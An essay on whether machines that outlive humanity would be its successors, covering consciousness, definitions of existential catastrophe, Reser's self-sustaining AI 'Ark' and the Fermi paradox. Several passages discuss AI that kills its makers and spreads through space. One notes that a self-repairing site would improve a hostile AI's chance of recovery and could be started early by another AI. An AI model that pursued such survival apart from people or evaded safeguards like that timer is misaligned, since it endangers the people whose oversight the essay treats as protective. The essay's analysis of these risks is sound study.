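A being is conscious if it has experiences, such as seeing colours or feeling pain. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a society with advanced technology and great wealth but no conscious beings to benefit, and compared it to a Disneyland without children. Its factories might run perfectly and its probes might reach other stars, but nothing would be good or bad for the machines.

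In The Trajectory's *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*, the astronomer Martin Rees argues that whether machines would be a successor depends on whether they are conscious. He sees humanity as a stepping stone between Darwinian life and artificial minds that build their own successors. He thinks the real tragedy would be wasting the chance of a far more diverse future, not losing the human species.

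Daniel Faggella, who hosts that interview series, uses the term "worthy successor" for an AI so capable and so morally valuable that people should prefer it to humanity as the one to shape the future. He has said it would need to be conscious and able to keep developing new abilities and forms. In an interview with NonZero Newsletter (2026), he also discussed which kinds of succession to avoid, so he does not welcome every AI that might replace people. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, another guest in the series, has a different successor in mind, which Faggella names in the title of their interview, *A Wiser, AI-Powered Civilization is the “Successor”*. Such a civilisation could still include people.

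Nobody has a reliable test for machine consciousness. An AI trained on human writing can describe grief convincingly whether or not it feels any. If Rees's advice depends on whether the machines are conscious, people would want to know that before they stepped aside, but after a sudden catastrophe nobody would be left to find out.

### Whose values

An AI might pursue what is truly good and still create a world that people would find alien. Forethought offers four replies. The future will probably fall far short of the best possible one anyway, so handing control to AI only has to turn out better than the alternative. Human values will change enormously over long periods even without AI. People and AIs could agree to run the nearby part of space according to present-day values and devote distant regions to whatever is most valuable. On many philosophical views, what is objectively valuable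 is what people would want if they could reflect on it perfectly.

The deal would make no sense after extinction, because nobody would live in the nearby region. But the reply about alternatives would become stronger, because the alternative to a strange machine civilisation would then be an empty planet instead of a human future. A person can therefore consistently hope that machines would carry on after a catastrophe and still oppose taking any risk of one.

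### Four kinds of survivor

The table applies the four conditions to four possible outcomes.

| What the machines do | Self-sustaining | Descended from human culture | Worthwhile values | Conscious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only keep data centres powered | Only if they can make new parts | Barely | None apparent | Depends on what the computers run |
| Continue science without consciousness | Only if they can make new parts | Yes | Yes, if knowledge is valuable in itself | No |
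| Preserve human archives for 50 years, then fail | No | Yes | Yes | Unknown |
| Bring people back from stored cells | Long enough to raise them | Yes | Apparently | The people are |

Machines that only keep data centres powered are much like the garden light, even if their repairs are sophisticated. If the computers run only the software that schedules those repairs, the system does nothing but maintain itself. Hanson's idea of descent might still count it as a successor, but it would not meet Faggella's or Rees's conditions. The verdict would change if conscious minds were running on the computers, because the machines would then be keeping those minds alive.

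People are more evenly split on whether machines that continued science without consciousness would be successors. These machines would build on human discoveries and might answer questions that people had asked for centuries. Someone who thinks knowledge is worth having even if nobody experiences having it would consider them successors. Bostrom's example supports the opposite view, since a proof seems to benefit nobody if no one ever understands it with pleasure or curiosity. The machines' discoveries might become valuable later if a conscious reader found them.

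The same hope is the main reason to preserve an archive, but an archive may have to last far longer than 50 years before anyone finds it. *Surviving global risks through the preservation of humanity's data on the Moon* suggests that the next non-human civilisation on Earth might appear in around 100 million years. It proposes storing data and DNA on the Moon and marking the sites with patterns of small craters. One reader of the paper thought 100 million years far too short, given how rarely intelligence seems to evolve. Another replied that it was plausible if other mammals, or even primates, survived. On either view, a durable object would be more useful to a later civilisation than a machine caretaker that broke down after 50 years.

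Human survivors would be a more realistic audience. If a few thousand people lived through the pandemic, archives that the machines kept working for 50 years could help the survivors' children relearn medicine and engineering. The machines would then have been very useful without being humanity's successor. If the machines were conscious, their 50 years might also have value in themselves, just as a human society can be worthwhile even if it dies out.

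Machines that bring people back are closer to rescuers than successors. *Why They Disagree* maps the views of speakers, some of whom expect AI to protect humanity and others who expect it to carry on humanity's legacy. Here the machines would do both in turn. They would need to start quickly, because fertility clinics keep embryos in liquid nitrogen, which gradually boils away unless somebody refills the tanks. They would also need an artificial womb that could carry a human from fertilisation to birth, which nobody has built.

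Raising the children might be even harder. *There's No Place Like Home (in Our Own Solar System)* (2020) considers sending frozen embryos to other stars and notes that human babies die without constant care, so the mission would seem to need humanlike robots. *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* (2018) cites the palaeoanthropologist Ian Tattersall's prediction that a group of children stranded without adults would develop pathologically and die out. Robots could hold a baby and talk to it, but the paper warns that people may first need to understand much better what human company contributes to a child's development.

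### Extinction as a catastrophe whatever follows

Many people think none of these outcomes would make up for extinction. One reason is that eight billion people would have died, and nothing the machines did later could benefit them. If someone killed a family and moved a happier one into the house, the second family's happiness would not make up for the murders. This objection would apply equally if the victims were conscious machines, so it doesn't assume that biological life is better than artificial life.

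Another reason is that people care about human life continuing, not only about the total amount of knowledge or happiness in the universe. *How To Solve Moral Conundrums with Computability Theory* (2018) quotes the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who writes that people are not "concerned solely with humanity's bare survival" but want future generations to flourish. Machines could copy every book without satisfying that wish. An essay in *Imagining the Digital Future* treats preventing extinction as the overriding priority, without which efforts to become more resilient are meaningless.

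Lovely writes that Google co-founder Larry Page has reportedly dismissed efforts to prevent extinction by AI and protect human consciousness as "speciesist" and "sentimental nonsense". Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, a summary of a press essay about people with such views, quotes a man named Lanier as saying that they are few but hold very influential positions.

Hanson takes the loss seriously. In comments on Econlib (2016), he defended his views on a future full of brain emulations, which are computer copies of particular human brains. He mocked the idea that only beings made of certain atoms can be conscious or matter morally. But he also wrote that an event that reduced the total value of the future from 5.0 to 4.9 would be "a HUGE harm" if that total was huge. Most people would consider human extinction a far greater loss than 2%. His figure is also a poor guide to a pandemic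 in 2026, which would leave no society of emulated people behind.

### What Ord's definition leaves open

Ord defines existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which would normally cover human extinction. But he adds that "humanity" should include any new kinds of moral agent that people give rise to. Humanity's potential would therefore survive if the remaining machines were moral agents and could build as good a future as people might have built, but not if they merely kept servers running. We can't tell from the definition which case would apply, because it doesn't specify what the potential consists of or which machines would count as moral agents.

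Bostrom's definition leaves a similar gap. It refers to "Earth-originating intelligent life" and its potential for desirable development, so an intelligent machine could count without being part of humanity. But someone still has to judge which development is desirable, so two people could both accept Ord's one-in-ten estimate for AI and disagree about which futures it covers.

If machines brought people back from frozen cells or embryos, humanity would have been extinct between the last death and the first new birth, but its potential might have survived. That would depend on whether the machines later let people govern themselves. Even if the potential did survive, the pandemic would still be the worst disaster in human history, though it would not be what Ord calls an existential catastrophe, which requires the loss of humanity's long-term potential.

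*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) concentrates on human survival to avoid some of these problems, on the grounds that people should agree about survival more easily than about what benefits humanity. But it says that even survival is ambiguous, because people might disagree about whether humanity was extinct if no biological humans remained but emulations of them kept running.

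### Reser's Ark

Jared Reser's *An Artificial Intelligence That Simulates Human Working Memory* (2022) proposes building a successor in advance. Reser fears that a pandemic, a war or an asteroid could kill everyone, and that all computers would then shut down within a few weeks. His "von Neumann's Ark" would be an AI that survived the disaster, kept improving itself and continued human science and art. He suggests putting copies in deep bunkers, on the Moon or Mars, or in orbit.

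The smallest version would need solar arrays it could maintain, an archive of human knowledge, and robots able to repair and extend the system. It would not have to copy itself at first, as long as it could use simple tools to make better ones.

Reser acknowledges that no robot on the market can find ore, dig it up and purify it for chips and batteries. He adds that even warehouse robots cannot repair themselves, and that nobody has solved the problem of maintaining solar panels and batteries without people. He writes that he could buy solar panels, a 3D printer and several kinds of robot, let a leading language model control them all, and still not come close to a machine that reproduces. He also lists long-term planning without supervision as a gap, though it is a smaller obstacle for the AI agents of 2026.

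He guesses that a well-funded institution could build a prototype that maintained itself indefinitely in about ten years, and a basic version much sooner. The basic version is plausible if it relies on stored parts. Ten years seems very optimistic for the full version, because a single bunker would have to do the work of the whole AI production chain.

Reser thinks the AI could also clone people, since plenty of human DNA would be left. Getting the DNA would be the easy part, because laboratories have already stored many complete human genomes as computer files. The AI would still need egg cells, an artificial womb and a way to bring up children.

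He believes his idea is new, and reports that GPT and Gemini confirmed this after 45 minutes of research. But *About the Chasm Separating the Goals of Hilbert's Consistency Program* (2018), a paper on mathematical logic, had already proposed something similar. It suggested assembling a fleet of computers, robots and frozen human embryos in case global warming makes the Earth uninhabitable. The machines would spend a few thousand years restoring the climate, and people could then return.

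The logic paper treats the machines as temporary caretakers. Reser, by contrast, calls the loss of *Homo sapiens* "trivial" compared with the loss of everything it has learned, though he agrees with the physicist Max Tegmark that it would be tragic for an unconscious AI to replace people and colonise the galaxy. This is a problem for an Ark built around a language model, because he doubts that such models are conscious in the way people are. To avoid that outcome, the Ark would have to invent conscious machines later, as he expects a superintelligence to do.

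An Ark would also weaken whatever protection people get from AI's dependence on them, because a site that can run and repair itself after everyone dies improves an AI's chance of recovery, whoever or whatever caused the deaths. The builders could reduce this danger by keeping the site switched off until people stopped resetting a timer, but they would have to trust that no other AI could start it early.

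### The empty sky

The galaxy is around ten billion years old and contains hundreds of billions of stars, but astronomers have found no sign of another civilisation. This puzzle is called the *Fermi paradox*. One possible explanation is that civilisations usually destroy themselves. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (Ivliev, 2026) describes Michael Garrett's version, in which AI develops so quickly that it ends civilisations before they are securely established on several planets.

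AI that killed its makers and carried on could still spread through space by sending out self-replicating von Neumann probes, whose copies might long outlive the species that launched the first one. *Fermi and Lotka* (2018) points out that a single success could be enough to fill the universe with them. *Cosmological thinking* (2010) cites the physicist Frank Tipler's estimate that probes travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could colonise the galaxy in about 200 million years. Since nobody has seen any, Tipler concluded that humans are the only intelligent species in the galaxy.

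Ivliev calculates that even a modest programme could spread probes far. A 10 kg probe moving at 1% of the speed of light has about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy. Launching one a year would take an average of only 1.4 megawatts if no energy was lost, which is less than an ordinary data centre uses. In 10,000 years, the programme could launch one to each of the roughly 10,000 target systems within 100 light-years. If each successful probe built two or three more, there would be between a million and a billion within a few million years.

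AI that failed once its makers died would explain the silence better. If a civilisation lost its people while its AI still needed them, the power would fail and nothing would ever leave the planet. Ivliev also thinks civilisations probably fail before AI can extend their industry beyond their home planet, but he does not attribute this to AI's dependence on its makers.

This explanation would have to apply to almost every civilisation. Suppose 100 of them in our part of the galaxy had reached humanity's present stage long ago. If machines had survived and spread visibly from 10% of them, the chance of seeing nothing would be about one in 38,000. If machines had spread from only 1%, the chance would be 37%. The failures would also have to be permanent. A few thousand survivors might rebuild and try again, and so might a new species 100 million years later, which is a short delay compared with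 the age of the galaxy.

The silence could have other explanations even if machines often outlive their makers. *Fermi and Lotka* argues that probes might find it almost as hard to spread as living things do. *Survival Strategies* (2008) suggests that any system able to last that long might decide that releasing probes was not in its interest. Ivliev replies to a similar argument that some expansion would still be a sensible precaution against disaster, and would take so few resources that not every civilisation would refuse. However, he expects this expansion to be quiet, which weakens his evidence, because astronomers could easily miss a 10 kg probe among the asteroids.

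We may also see no signs of other civilisations because intelligent life is extremely rare. Ivliev cites Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Ord, who found that the uncertainties in biology are large enough that humans could plausibly be alone in the observable universe. If no other civilisation ever built AI, the lack of signs is not evidence about whether AI tends to outlive its makers.
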